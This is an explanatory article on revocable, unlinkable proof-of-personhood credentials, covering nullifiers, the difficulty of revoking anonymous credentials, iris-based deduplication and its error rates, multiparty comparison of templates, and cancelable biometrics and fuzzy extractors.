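# Revocable and Unlinkable Proof-of-Personhood Credentials

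## What a personhood credential is and how it can be compromised

A personhood credential is a digital credential that lets someone show a website or app, without saying who they are, that they are a real person and don't already have an account there. An issuer, which could be a government, a company or a non-profit, grants the credential after checking that the applicant is human and does not already have one from it. The idea draws on anonymous credentials, which cryptographers have studied since the 1980s and which let a holder prove a single fact, such as being over 18, and reveal nothing else. It also draws on "proof-of-personhood" systems, which blockchain communities later built so that one party could not gain extra votes by opening many accounts. Security researchers call posing as many people in this way a Sybil attack. World, a private project that scans people's irises, says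 it has verified about 18 million people (Porcelli, *Clear Human Web*, 2026).

People will lose personhood credentials, and thieves and fraudsters will get hold of some. A bank can cancel and replace a stolen card because it knows whose card it was, but an issuer of personhood credentials should know as little as possible about who holds which credential. This causes most of the difficulty in cancelling and replacing these credentials. Most of the remaining difficulty comes from using faces, fingers and eyes to tell applicants apart.

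### Why websites want proof of a person

Programs accounted for over 53% of web traffic in 2025, according to Porcelli. This matters more because people and websites are losing the ability to tell which visitors are programs.

The best evidence on whether people can tell humans from machines comes from the three-party Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine simultaneously, then picks the human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analysed 1,023 such games of up to five minutes, played by 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, won 73% of its games, so interrogators did worse than chance. Without the persona, the same model won only 36%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, which suggests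 that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. In a further study with 15-minute games, the newer GPT-5 won 59% of 150 games. Interrogators who knew about language models or often used chatbots were no better at identifying them.

Machines have been less successful at passing as human in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test of systems that converse aloud, found none that passed. In this test, the listeners with the most experience of AI did do better (79% accuracy, against 64% for the least experienced). Some issuers of personhood credentials would rely on acquaintances to vouch for an applicant, so it also matters whether a machine can imitate a particular person. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a system from ten years of one author's messages and compared its imitation of that author with imitations by the author's friends. The judges, who were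 other friends and colleagues, preferred the machine's imitation in 7 of 10 rounds, though with so few rounds that could easily be luck.

Websites have mostly relied on CAPTCHAs, puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for programs. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial solving services and eight AI browser agents on live test pages protected by four widely used defences. Every service got through Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which can show image puzzles, in all of its 100 trials. The services charged between $0.10 and $5 per thousand puzzles. Their success rates against reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle and scores the visitor's browser and behaviour in the background, ranged from 0 to 63% and averaged 23%. Results for the agents were mixed. One failed every attempt, and another, Perplexity's Comet, declined to fill in the login forms.

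Background scoring is vulnerable because ordinary people must be able to earn a good score through ordinary browsing, and attackers can earn one the same way. Ousat and colleagues found that trust earned this way carried over from one agent to another, and that the defence then added no measurable cost to each further attempt.

Some researchers still think that better puzzles can work. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) proposes tasks that people solve by intuition but that agents, which tend to over-plan, can solve only with a great deal of computation. This may well help for a time, and it may be enough for the many sites that only want to make abuse unprofitable. But Porcelli cites work in which an adaptive solver recovered from each new defence within months. Even a well-designed puzzle shows at best that somebody solved it, and one person can solve a thousand. A site that wants to give each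 person one vote, one free trial or one account therefore needs some way of counting people.

### Two requirements

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) defines the credential by two requirements. One is a credential limit, which means that an issuer gives at most one credential to each eligible person. To enforce this limit, the issuer needs an effective check at enrolment that the applicant has not already received one. Because credentials can change hands afterwards, the issuer must also either set an expiry date or regularly check that the original holder still has the credential.

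The other requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. A holder uses a different pseudonym with each service. The issuer cannot trace what the holder does, and services cannot match up their records of the same person, even if they all pool what they know. The issuer should therefore store as little as possible about each applicant. A service should learn only that the visitor holds a valid credential and, if the visitor agrees, that the visitor has not yet used it there.

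The limit applies per issuer, so somebody who enrols with three issuers can hold three credentials. Adler and colleagues chose this as a compromise between unlimited credentials and a single issuer. If credentials were unlimited, a service could not stop one person from posing as many. If there were only one issuer, it would hold a great deal of power, and people who distrusted it would have to use it anyway or go without a credential. They considered a handful of credentials per person tolerable because three accounts do far less damage than a hundred.

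The scheme limits how many people a holder can pretend to be, but neither requirement restricts what the holder does after proving personhood. Alice can prove that she is a person and then post text that a language model wrote.

### From enrolment to use

Suppose Alice's issuer accepts passports. (Issuers can also compare biometrics, or rely on people who already have credentials to vouch for newcomers.) The issuer checks that her passport is genuine and looks for its number in a register of numbers already used to enrol. The number is not there, so the issuer adds it and lets her continue.

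Alice's phone now generates a pair of keys. The private key is a long secret number that stays on the phone. The phone computes the public key from it, and anyone may see the public key. In the design that Adler and colleagues sketch, the issuer keeps a list of valid public keys and lets each successful applicant add exactly one. To protect privacy, the issuer can keep its register of passport numbers apart from its list of keys and record nothing that links entries in the two. It also has to be careful with timestamps, because a passport number and a key that arrived in the same minute probably belong to the same person. Some designs go further and use a blind signature, with which the issuer signs a value that it cannot see or later recognise, so it has no link to record.

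Alice first visits a discussion forum. Her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is roughly "I hold a private key that matches some public key on the issuer's list". The forum's software can check the proof, but the proof doesn't reveal which key is hers. If Alice instead proved her membership everywhere by pointing to her public key on the list, every service would see the same key and could use it to track her across services.

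On its own, that would let Alice open as many accounts as she liked, since each new proof could have come from a new person. So her phone also sends a nullifier, a value that it computes from her secret and the service she is visiting. Write *s* for the secret, *c* for the name of the service, and *F* for a one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute and infeasible to run backwards. The nullifier is

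*n* = *F*(*s*, *c*).

The same *s* and *c* always give the same *n*. The zero-knowledge proof must also show that the nullifier was computed from *s* and *c*, and that this *s* is the secret behind a key on the list. Otherwise Alice could make up a random number each time. If she tries to register at the forum again, the forum finds her *n* in its records and rejects her, or counts the attempt against her allowance if it permits several accounts per person.

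Next, Alice joins an online marketplace, where *c* is different and so *n* is different. Nobody without *s* can tell that the forum's and the marketplace's values of *n* came from the same phone. Each service can keep its value as Alice's service pseudonym, a lasting name for her only at that service. If she cheats buyers, the marketplace can ban the pseudonym, and she cannot return under a new one with the same credential. The credential system does not reveal the ban to the forum.

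The drawback of this separation is that sites cannot work out how many different people visit them in total. In Porcelli's example, which also uses an Alice, several sites that add up their visitors count her once per site, and nobody can correct the total without breaking the separation that protects her. The protection covers only the credential, so a site that recognises her browser or has her email address can still track her by those means.

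### Five kinds of compromise

Much can go wrong in this story, and the remedy depends on which part failed.

In the simplest case, Alice loses the phone that holds her key, or somebody steals it and gets into it. Only that credential, her entry on the list of valid keys, needs to be cancelled, and she remains entitled to a new one. Theft does more harm than loss because a thief can open accounts in her place at services she has never used. A thief who has *s* and can see a service's records can also work out which pseudonym there is hers, since all her nullifiers come from *s*. Cancelling the credential stops the thief from opening new accounts, but it doesn't undo what the thief has already learned about her old ones.

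An issuer that enrols people by iris or fingerprint usually keeps a template, the data it computed from the scan, so that it can compare later applicants with everyone already enrolled. If the template database leaks, Alice's private key is still safe on her phone and her credential still works. But the issuer has to stop relying on her leaked template and replace it, preferably with one that nobody can match with the old one.

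Some failures put many credentials in doubt at once. A scanner that an issuer uses at enrolment, or the chip that guards private keys in some model of phone, may turn out to have a flaw. Adler and colleagues note that it is difficult to verify that proprietary biometric hardware is free of backdoors. When a flaw is found, the issuer has to stop trusting the device, and every credential that depended on it becomes suspect, including those of honest holders. The theft of the issuer's signing key, the secret with which it marks credentials as genuine, is worse, because whoever has that key can issue credentials to people who don't exist. A dishonest issuer can do the same without stealing a key. The remedy is to cancel the signing key, but this also invalidates the credentials that rest on it, and many blameless holders then have to get new ones.

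An applicant might commit fraud at enrolment by using a forged document, or by having two separate circles of friends vouch for them to get two credentials from an issuer that relies on vouching. The resulting credential is cryptographically valid, so examining it does not reveal the fraud. The issuer has to cancel it and, if the fraudster already has a legitimate credential, should not replace it. If the fraudster enrolled with Alice's passport, the issuer also has to clear her passport number, which the register now lists as used, before she can enrol herself. This fraud is harder to detect than the loss of a phone because the fraudster, unlike the phone's owner, has good reason not to report it.

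Finally, a holder may rent out a credential or hand it over under threat. The key, template, issuer and enrolment are all sound, but the wrong person is using the credential. That person's access needs to end. Cancelling the whole credential does this, but it also shuts out a holder who acted under duress and may need the credential more than most.

### A body cannot be reissued

Biometrics are attractive to issuers because nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint, while around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to World Bank figures cited by Adler and colleagues. They work as a check against double enrolment because the body part is, as Adler and colleagues put it, "persistent and unique". The same properties make a leak hard to repair, because Alice can't replace her irises the way a bank can replace her card number.

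Encrypting the database makes a leak less likely to do harm, and some researchers propose spreading the storage over several parties. Neither measure helps the issuer recover from a harmful leak. To recover, the issuer would need to compute a new template from the same eye and make the old one useless, while still recognising Alice if she tries to enrol twice. These aims conflict because a new template with nothing detectable in common with the old one is good for privacy but may keep the issuer from noticing that both come from the same person.

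Avoiding biometrics eases the tension but does not remove it. A government can replace a passport, and the new one may have a different number. An issuer that recognises people by passport number alone could then let the same person enrol again. To prevent this, it would need a number that stays the same for life, or a link that the government maintains between the old document and the new one. Whatever an issuer uses to tell people apart has to stay the same when everything else is replaced, so it will tend to be the hardest thing to replace when it leaks.

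### Which credential belongs to Alice?

The other basic difficulty is cancelling a credential after its user loses control of it. In an appendix on implementation, Adler and colleagues ask how an issuer that stores no information about a user after enrolment would know which credential to cancel.

Alice goes back to her issuer with her passport and says that somebody has stolen the phone that holds her credential. The issuer finds the passport number in its register, so it knows that she enrolled. It also has a list of, say, ten million public keys, but no record of which one is hers. If it gave her a new credential and left the old one valid, there would be two valid credentials for one person, and anyone willing to report a theft every month could collect a dozen in a year. If it refused, Alice would be locked out of every service that asks for proof of personhood.

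Keeping a record that ties her passport to her key would solve this problem. The record need not reveal what she does online, because the zero-knowledge proofs still hide her key from the services. Adler and colleagues write that, for a single issuer, the practical benefits of keeping the link may outweigh the loss of privacy, as long as the issuer cannot track how people use their credentials. They also advise issuers that store identifying information for recovery to encrypt it. So the difficulty is partly a matter of choice. But anyone who stole the record, or compelled the issuer to hand it over, could learn who holds which credential. If a flaw in the proofs ever exposed the keys, the record would also link people's names to their accounts.

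They list several partial solutions as options for issuers that prefer not to keep the link, but they did not build or test any of them.

The simplest remedy for a stolen credential is a short expiry. If credentials last 30 days, a thief can use a stolen one for at most 30 days, and for about 15 on average if the theft happens at a random point in that period. The owner waits for it to expire and then renews. The issuer doesn't need to know which key was stolen, because every key expires, whether all at once or on its own schedule. This only works if renewal requires a new check of the person's passport or biometrics. If the old key were enough, the thief could renew too, and could do so before the owner. Short expiry periods therefore require frequent checks, which are a nuisance for everyone and a real obstacle for people who find the technology hard to use.

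Alternatively, the issuer could give Alice a back-up code at enrolment and store the code, or something computed from it, next to her public key without her name. If she loses her phone, she presents the code and the issuer cancels the key stored with it. Until then, the issuer does not know which key is hers. A hardware token, a small physical device that she keeps in a drawer, can serve the same purpose, as can security questions whose answers do not identify her. Adler and colleagues concede that methods like these would violate some of the strict requirements that cryptographers set for anonymous credentials, but think they may still be suitable. However, people also lose codes, or keep them in the same bag as the phone.

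If an ecosystem has several issuers, Alice can enrol with another when one cannot help her recover a lost or stolen credential. With only one issuer, she would have no other way to get a credential. However, a thief would still have the first credential after she enrols elsewhere, and each additional issuer that a service accepts raises the number of accounts one person can open there.

Adler and colleagues also point out that letting holders quickly cancel a compromised credential reduces the incentive to steal one, but making credentials too easy to cancel and replace weakens the limit of one per person. In the Alice example, a new key means a new *s*, which changes every nullifier, so a marketplace that banned her last week would not recognize her. Adler and colleagues suggest that some issuers may accept a recovery process that sometimes fails in exchange for knowing less about their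 holders.

That may be reasonable for lost phones, but it is harder to accept for fraud, because codes and tokens only help someone who wants a credential cancelled. If a fraudster obtained a credential at enrolment, expiry is the only one of these measures that works against it, and only if the fraudster cannot pass the same check again.

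## How issuers check that a person has not enrolled before

Checking that an applicant has not already enrolled is called deduplication. WorldDAO's *Building Blocks*, a chapter of World's white paper, describes it as the hardest challenge for any proof-of-personhood system. The kind of evidence an issuer uses for the check also determines what information it must keep about people afterwards.

### Documents, vouching and biometrics

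Adler and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that an applicant is new: identity documents, the word of other people, and biometrics.

Checking documents requires the issuer to store the least data, because a list of the numbers already used is enough, as with Alice's passport. But the check is only as reliable as the document. Some passports and national identity cards carry a chip with data that the government has signed, which makes them hard to forge. For many other documents, the applicant has to send a photo or video, which a forger can fake. Many people also have no documents. EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023), who designed a deduplication system for aid programmes with the International Committee of the Red Cross, report in *Janus* that people fleeing a conflict often lose their papers and that some governments refuse to issue any to certain groups. Phone numbers are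 a poor substitute because one person can easily get several.

Vouching systems, which Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) review in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, usually start with a few members the issuer already trusts, who then vouch for newcomers. The issuer looks for fraud in the pattern of connections, so it has to keep a record of who vouched for whom. Adler and colleagues suggest that it could also look at location, transactions and device use, which would require keeping much more data. An issuer that asks for no identity documents or biometric scans may therefore still hold a record of its members' friendships. Even with these records, vouching is better at showing that a person exists than that they have not enrolled before. Aid organisations sometimes ask community leaders to identify recipients, but EdalatNejad and colleagues point out that people are bad at remembering over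 a long period who has already registered.

An issuer that uses biometrics to detect repeat enrolments must keep a template of every person it enrols. Red Cross policy is that biometric data should generally stay on the person's device. EdalatNejad and colleagues could not follow this policy, because someone trying to register twice would not hand over the record of their first registration.

### From an eye to a code

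World's iris scanner, the Orb, takes infrared images of both eyes and runs on-device checks that a live human is present. Software then turns each image into a string of bits called an iris code. WorldDAO's *Biometrics* describes the steps in this conversion.

The software first finds the iris, the pupil, the eyelids and any lashes in the way, and rejects images that are blurred or show too little of the iris. It then unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, which cancels out differences in pupil size and in distance from the camera. Finally, it applies filters that respond to lines and edges at a grid of points. At each point it records two bits for the signs of the filter's response, but not its strength, which varies with the lighting. Together these bits form a code. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 12,800 bits per eye. An accompanying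 mask marks the bits that lashes or other obstructions made unreliable.

Two images of the same eye almost never give exactly the same code, so the issuer can't just look the code up in a list, as it would a passport number. It measures how far apart two codes are:

*d* = *h* / *m*

Here *m* is the number of positions usable in both codes, and *h* is the number of those positions where the bits differ. If *d* is below a chosen threshold, the system treats the codes as coming from the same eye. Because people tilt their heads, the system repeats the comparison for 31 small rotations of the code.

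Codes from two unrelated eyes agree about as often as two series of coin tosses, so *d* is close to 0.5. Picking the best of several rotations lowers the average to 0.45. For two images of the same eye, WorldDAO reports a median of about 0.08 within one session and about 0.2 between sessions, which were often weeks apart, with values generally below 0.3. The issuer sets the threshold between the same-eye and different-eye values. A higher threshold catches more people who try to enroll again but also wrongly matches more strangers.

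### How errors grow with enrolment

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly counts as matches. After a false match, the issuer turns away an honest newcomer. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own earlier record that the system fails to recognise as matches, and these errors let people enrol twice.

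Suppose that the false match rate *p* is one in a billion, and that *N* = 18 million people have enrolled, about as many as World says it has verified. The system compares a newcomer with all of them, and any one accidental match is enough to block the application. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ *Np* = 0.018,

or about 1.8%. So a rate that sounds negligible turns away roughly one honest applicant in 55. With a billion people enrolled, it would turn away 63%.

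The population contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs of people, or about 162 trillion. If one in a billion of these pairs falsely matches, there are 162,000 false matches, and the system would have turned away roughly that many honest applicants while growing from zero to 18 million people. *Searching for Doppelgangers* calls this a "biometric birthday problem", after the puzzle in which a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include a shared birthday. The number of pairs grows with the square of the population, so doubling enrolment quadruples the false matches.

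The chance of a false non-match does not rise as more people enroll, because a person who returns has only one earlier record to match.

An issuer that scans both eyes can reject a person as already enrolled only when both eyes match an earlier record, or when either one does. Suppose each eye has a false match rate *p* and a false non-match rate *q*, and errors in the two eyes are independent. If both eyes must match, the false match rate falls to *p*², but the false non-match rate rises to about 2*q*, because a returning person gets through when either eye fails to match. If one matching eye is enough, the rates are about 2*p* and *q*². WorldDAO calculates that the one-eye rule would become unworkable at a few million users and concludes that a system for billions must require both. Requiring both wrongly rejects fewer newcomers but lets more people enrol twice. For one leading commercial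 algorithm, WorldDAO cites a single-eye false non-match rate of 4.5% at a false match rate of one in 100 million. Nearly 9% of second enrolments would then succeed under the both-eyes rule.

### Published error rates

World claims a false match rate far below one in a billion. WorldDAO puts it at one in 40 trillion. At that rate, comparing every pair among 18 million people would produce about four false matches.

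The test WorldDAO published is too small to have measured that figure directly. It used 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people and classified every pair correctly, but an error-free test of that size can at best show that the true rate is below about one in 800,000. WorldDAO also estimates that the probability of two different eyes producing codes closer than 0.38 is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The square of this is one in 39 trillion, so the claim probably assumes that both eyes must match and that their errors are independent. If a poor scan affects both eyes at once, the true rate could be higher. WorldDAO says that it needs larger and more diverse datasets.

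Such a low rate would be very hard to measure directly. In *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes*, Daugman, who invented the iris code, reported 200 billion comparisons among 632,500 iris images from people of 152 nationalities. A test would need 200 times as many comparisons to expect even one event with odds of one in 40 trillion.

Independent tests have found higher error rates, though for other companies' software. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a programme called IREX that tests iris recognition on images the developers have never seen. In one round, the most accurate algorithm for comparing two images missed 0.57% of true matches at a false match rate of one in 100,000. A later round searched a database of 500,000 people. Biometric Update's *Idemia iris recognition algorithm tops leaderboard in NIST biometric accuracy testing* reports that the leading algorithm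 in 2020, using one eye, missed 0.51% of enrolled people when NIST allowed 1% of searches for people outside the database to return a false match. By the formula above, the same setting would wrongly match about 30% of newcomers if 18 million people were enrolled. In results that the vendor Neurotechnology publicised, using a second eye cut the miss rate from 1.07% to 0.33%, with false matches again held at 1% of searches, according to Biometric Update's *As iris biometrics takes on greater prominence, Neurotechnology touts NIST results*.

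World has published the code of its iris software, so outsiders could test it in the same way. But *Lowering the Barrier to IREX Participation* (Khan, Flynn and Czajka, 2026) describes its assessment of open-source iris software under IREX's protocols as the first, which implies that nobody had yet tested World's code under them.

Most of these tests also assume that people are not trying to fool the system, but someone enrolling twice has good reason to try. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *BioBind*, studied this for faces, using a database of volunteers who changed their appearance on request. At the threshold they chose, 1.8% of attempts to enrol again succeeded. More people would succeed if an issuer allowed repeated attempts, so it has to limit attempts before it knows who is making them. Wang and colleagues assign this task to staff at the enrolment station.

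### Comparing codes that nobody holds whole

Someone who steals a database of iris codes can look for the same people in other databases. World and Janus both try to avoid creating a database whose codes can be read in any one place.

One way to protect the codes is to split each one into shares. For the code 1011, a computer might pick the random string 0110 and give it to one party. It would give a second party 1101, which has a 1 wherever the code and the random string differ. The two strings together recover the code, but each on its own is random, so a thief who steals only one learns nothing about the code, however much computing power the thief has.

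The parties must then compare a newcomer with the codes without putting the shares back together. World's system, designed by Bloemen and colleagues, does this with three parties and a different way of splitting the codes. Each secret number is represented by a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and each party receives one point on the line. Recovering the secret takes two points, because a single point is compatible with every possible secret. The real system applies the same idea in a finite number system. The parties can add secrets by adding their shares, and can multiply them with a small amount of communication. Computing on data that no participant can see is called secure multiparty computation.

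The comparison therefore has to consist of additions and multiplications. Bloemen and colleagues write the two values of a usable bit as 1 and −1, and every masked bit as 0. They multiply two codes position by position and add up the results. Positions that agree contribute 1 and positions that differ contribute −1, so the total is

*S* = (*m* − *h*) − *h* = *m* − 2*h*.

If *t* is the threshold, the test *h*/*m* < *t* is the same as *S* > (1 − 2*t*)*m*. The parties check this inequality jointly and can reveal only whether anybody in the database matched. Checking one applicant against 18 million people, with two eyes and 31 rotations, takes about 1.1 billion comparisons. Bloemen and colleagues reached 4.29 billion comparisons per second with eight high-end graphics processors per party, so the check would take about a quarter of a second.

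A thief who breaks into one of the three parties learns nothing about anyone's iris, but two parties' data is enough to rebuild every code, whether the two collude or the same thief breaches both. The design also assumes that each party follows the protocol, although Bloemen and colleagues say they could adapt it to parties that cheat. It does not protect data inside the Orb, which has to photograph the eye. Tools for Humanity, the company that developed the Orb, says that the Orb deletes all data after verification and that an encrypted copy goes to the user's own device.

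Janus works on a smaller scale, typically up to 10,000 recipients in one aid programme. It divides the work between a registration station in the field and a second party, such as the organisation's headquarters. The station learns only whether the applicant has already registered. EdalatNejad and colleagues built three versions. One splits the templates into shares, another encrypts them in a form that still allows calculation, and the third keeps them in a secure enclave, an isolated part of the station's processor. The times below are for checking one person's two irises.

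| Version of Janus | A thief at the station gets | A thief at the second party gets | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split templates | Random shares | Random shares | 39 seconds against 1,000 people |
| Encrypted templates | Encrypted templates without the key | The key without the templates | 40 seconds against 8,000 people |
| Secure enclave | Whole templates, but only by breaking the enclave | A signing key and no templates | Under 0.05 seconds against 8,000 people |

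EdalatNejad and colleagues recommend encryption for large programmes and splitting for small ones. The enclave is by far the fastest, but researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware.

The second party also helps if an armed group seizes the station. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan, they used biometric devices left behind by the US Army to identify people who had dealt with the Army. In Janus, the station can't check anyone without the second party's help, so headquarters can cut it off. The two parties can also refresh their data periodically. In the splitting version, both combine their shares with the same new random string and delete the old shares. The new shares still work together, but a thief can't recover the data by combining one party's share from before a refresh with the other's from after it.

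Private comparison doesn't by itself guarantee one credential per person. Wang and colleagues show that someone who enrols twice at the same time can get two credentials, even if the system makes no mistake, because neither check includes the other enrolment. Their prototype discards a result if the database has changed since the check. They could not tell from World's published protocol whether it has such a safeguard, and they did not audit the system in use.

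### The conflict with cancelable templates

Refreshing the shares changes what each party stores but not the underlying iris code, so it doesn't help once thieves have enough shares to rebuild the codes. Cancelable biometrics is meant for this situation. The system stores a transformed template and, after a leak, replaces it with one transformed differently. *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* (2023) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 24745, under which stored references "should not be linkable across applications or databases". Unlinkable templates conflict with deduplication, because the issuer still has to recognise people who come back.

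The conflict is clearest when each person has their own transformation. Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, PolyProtect, in *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*. If Alice says who she is, the system can fetch her secret parameters and apply them to her new scan. A newcomer has no enrolled identity to give, so the system has to transform the scan with every enrolled person's parameters in turn, and all of those parameters must be available wherever the search runs. In a test on faces from an aid project in Ethiopia, the correct person came first in the results 98.1% of the time without protection, and between 93.7% and 97.4% with it. Accuracy fell least with the settings that were easiest to reverse. The test only searched for people who had enrolled, so it doesn't show how many newcomers the system would wrongly match.

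Leaving the secret with the applicant does not work either. EdalatNejad and colleagues rule out methods that need a secret from the user, because someone who wants to enrol twice could supply a different secret the second time.

If the issuer transformed everyone's template in the same way, it could still compare them, but after a leak it would have to replace them all. World faces a similar task when it improves its iris code. WorldDAO's usual plan is to compute both an old-style and a new-style code for each newcomer, compare them with the two existing sets, and add only the new one. Nobody has to return for another scan, and people in the old set still can't enrol twice. After a leak, however, this plan would leave the stolen codes in use. To retire the old set, World would need iris images, which it could store itself, ask people to keep encrypted on their phones, or collect by scanning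 everyone again. A leak of stored images would be worse than a leak of codes. If World relied on phones or new scans, some people would not respond, and it would have to either keep their leaked codes or delete them and risk enrolling those people twice.

The main alternative is to leave the template unchanged and protect it by encrypting or splitting it. The two humanitarian projects took different approaches, although Red Cross staff took part in both. Stragapede and colleagues wanted a system that runs on a phone with no connection. They assumed that a thief would get everything on the phone, including any decryption key, so they chose a transformation. EdalatNejad and colleagues assumed two connected parties and a thief who reaches only one of them at a time, which let them keep nearly the full accuracy of ordinary matching. An online issuer with millions of holders is closer to the second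 case, and at that size it can't tolerate much loss of accuracy. With that approach, however, its templates are safe only while the parties stay separate.

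## Cancelable biometrics and other template protection

Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), in *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*, proposed cancelable biometrics as a way to make leaked templates useless. The system distorts each scan, or the features computed from it, in a repeatable way and keeps only the result. When the person returns, it distorts the new scan the same way and compares the two results. After a leak, it changes the distortion, so the stolen template no longer matches the person's newly distorted scans. Two organisations can also use different distortions, so neither can find its own customers in the other's files.

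Other methods use a biometric to unlock a secret, or compare encrypted templates without decrypting them. The methods differ mainly in what the system stores, what must stay secret and what changes after a leak.

### The criteria

*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the current edition of ISO/IEC 24745, defines what template protection should achieve. Irreversibility means that nobody can learn anything from a protected template about the scan or features behind it. Unlinkability means that nobody can match two protected templates with each other or with the person they came from. Renewability means that a system can make many unlinkable templates from one person and recognise the person with any of them. Revocability, a separate property, means that a system can permanently disable a particular template. After a leak, a system that can revoke templates but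 not renew them can do little except switch to another finger or the other eye, and each person has a limited number of these.

Stragapede and colleagues also take from a companion standard on testing the requirement that protection should not make the system worse at recognising people. This conflicts with irreversibility. A template that revealed nothing about a face would be useless for recognising it, and anyone who has a template and everything needed to compare it can try photographs until one matches. No working system can therefore meet the literal definition of irreversibility. In practice, researchers ask whether an attacker can compute features close enough to the originals to pass as the person.

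### Distorting and scrambling templates

Ratha, Chikkerur, Connell and Bolle worked out the original idea for fingerprints in *Generating Cancelable Fingerprint Templates* (2007). Fingerprint systems usually record minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. One of their methods lays a grid over the print and moves the cells, with their minutiae, according to a key. Several cells can land in the same place, so even someone who knows the key can't be sure which cell a point came from. The system stores the moved points, keeps the key secret and changes it after a leak. However, a point near the edge of a cell may fall into the next cell in a later scan and end up somewhere quite different. Another of their methods reduces these jumps by folding the surface smoothly.

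BioHashing works on any template that is a fixed-length list of numbers. The person carries a token, such as a card, with a secret number from which the system generates random directions. For each direction, the system multiplies the template by the direction entry by entry, adds the products, and records 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Alice's template is (3, −1, 2), the threshold is zero, and her token produces the directions (1, 2, −1) and (2, −1, 0). Multiplying the template by each direction, entry by entry, and adding the results gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and 6 + 1 + 0 = 7. The first total is below the threshold and the second is above it, so the system stores 01. A slightly different scan, (2.8, −0.9, 2.1), gives −1.1 and 6.5, and therefore the same bits. If the stored bits leak, Alice gets a new token. With the directions (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2), her first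 template gives 4 and −2, so the new record is 10. Real templates have hundreds of entries, and the protection relies heavily on the token staying secret.

*Ranking Based Locality Sensitive Hashing Enabled Cancelable Biometrics* (Jin, Lai and colleagues, 2017) presents Index-of-Max hashing, which is meant to work even if the token leaks. It also multiplies the template by random directions, but it puts the directions in groups and records only which one in each group gives the largest total. If a group consists of Alice's first two directions and (0, 1, 1), the totals are −1, 7 and 1, so the system records 2. It might repeat this for 300 groups and store the 300 numbers. To compare two people, it counts the positions at which their numbers agree. The code doesn't reveal the size of the features, since doubling every entry of the template would leave every number unchanged.

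In a second version of the method, the system shuffles the template in several ways, multiplies the shuffled copies entry by entry, and records the position of the largest product among the first *k*. Revocation means choosing new directions or new shuffles, and Jin and colleagues say neither has to be secret. To test renewal, they gave each fingerprint 100 replacement codes. The scores between old and new codes largely overlapped with the scores between different people, which is the desired result.

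Bloom-filter templates suit iris codes, which are grids of bits. The system cuts the grid into blocks, reads each column of a block as a binary number, and changes the bit at that position in a row of zeros to 1. For example, if a block has the columns 101, 011, 101 and 000, which stand for 5, 3, 5 and 0, the system sets positions 0, 3 and 5 in a row of eight, counting from zero, and stores 10010100. The row doesn't record the order of the columns or how often each occurred, so many different blocks lead to the same row.

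The original design makes such a template cancelable by flipping some bits in every column according to a secret key. If the key is 110, the system flips the first two bits of each column, the columns become 3, 5, 3 and 6, and the stored row is 00010110. A new key gives a new row, but in this example both rows contain three ones, and a thief could use that to guess that they belong together.

### Using a biometric to lock a secret

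Juels and Wattenberg, in *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme* (1999), instead proposed storing a secret that only a close enough scan can recover. The scheme uses an error-correcting code, which adds spare bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. A very simple code repeats each bit three times, so the secret 10 becomes the codeword 111000, and the receiver takes the majority of each three bits.

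Suppose that Alice's eye gives the six-bit reading 101100. The system combines the reading with the codeword by exclusive-or (XOR), which writes a 1 wherever the two differ:

111000 XOR 101100 = 010100.

It stores this offset, 010100, together with a hash of the codeword, the output of a one-way function. It discards the codeword and the reading. At Alice's next visit one bit has changed, and her eye reads 101000. The system computes

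010100 XOR 101000 = 111100.

The majority of 111 is 1 and the majority of 100 is 0, so the recovered secret is 10, which matches the hash. A stranger whose eye scan gives 010011 would get 000111, which decodes to 01 and fails the hash check.

Alice doesn't need a token, because the only secret is the codeword and a scan of her eye recovers it. To revoke the record, the system scans her again and chooses a new codeword. If the new codeword is 000111 and the reading is the same as the original, the new offset is 101011. Researchers have found ways to match offsets like these, so renewal alone doesn't guarantee unlinkability.

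The offset also reveals information about the eye. There are 64 possible six-bit readings but only four codewords, so a thief who has the offset knows that Alice's reading is one of four. In general, if the secret has *k* bits, 2^*k* candidates remain, and the thief can check each of them against the hash. The secret therefore has to be long, but a longer secret leaves fewer spare bits for repairing errors. World's iris codes typically differ in about 20% of their bits between sessions. If those errors were independent, a three-fold repetition code would get each secret bit wrong about 10% of the time, and the system would recover a 128-bit secret less than once in a million attempts. Repeating every bit 100 times would fix this, but a 128-bit secret would then take up an entire 12,800-bit iris code. Real systems use more efficient codes, but the same trade-off applies.

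In *Fuzzy Extractors* (2004), Dodis, Reyzin and Smith showed how to derive the secret from the biometric itself. One of their constructions begins like fuzzy commitment, by recovering the codeword 111000. The system combines this codeword with the stored offset to get 101100, Alice's exact reading at enrolment. It then feeds the reading and a random value, called a seed, into a function that produces a key. The system stores the offset and the seed, which don't have to be secret, and recomputes the key each time. After a leak, it chooses a new codeword and seed to produce a new key from the same eye.

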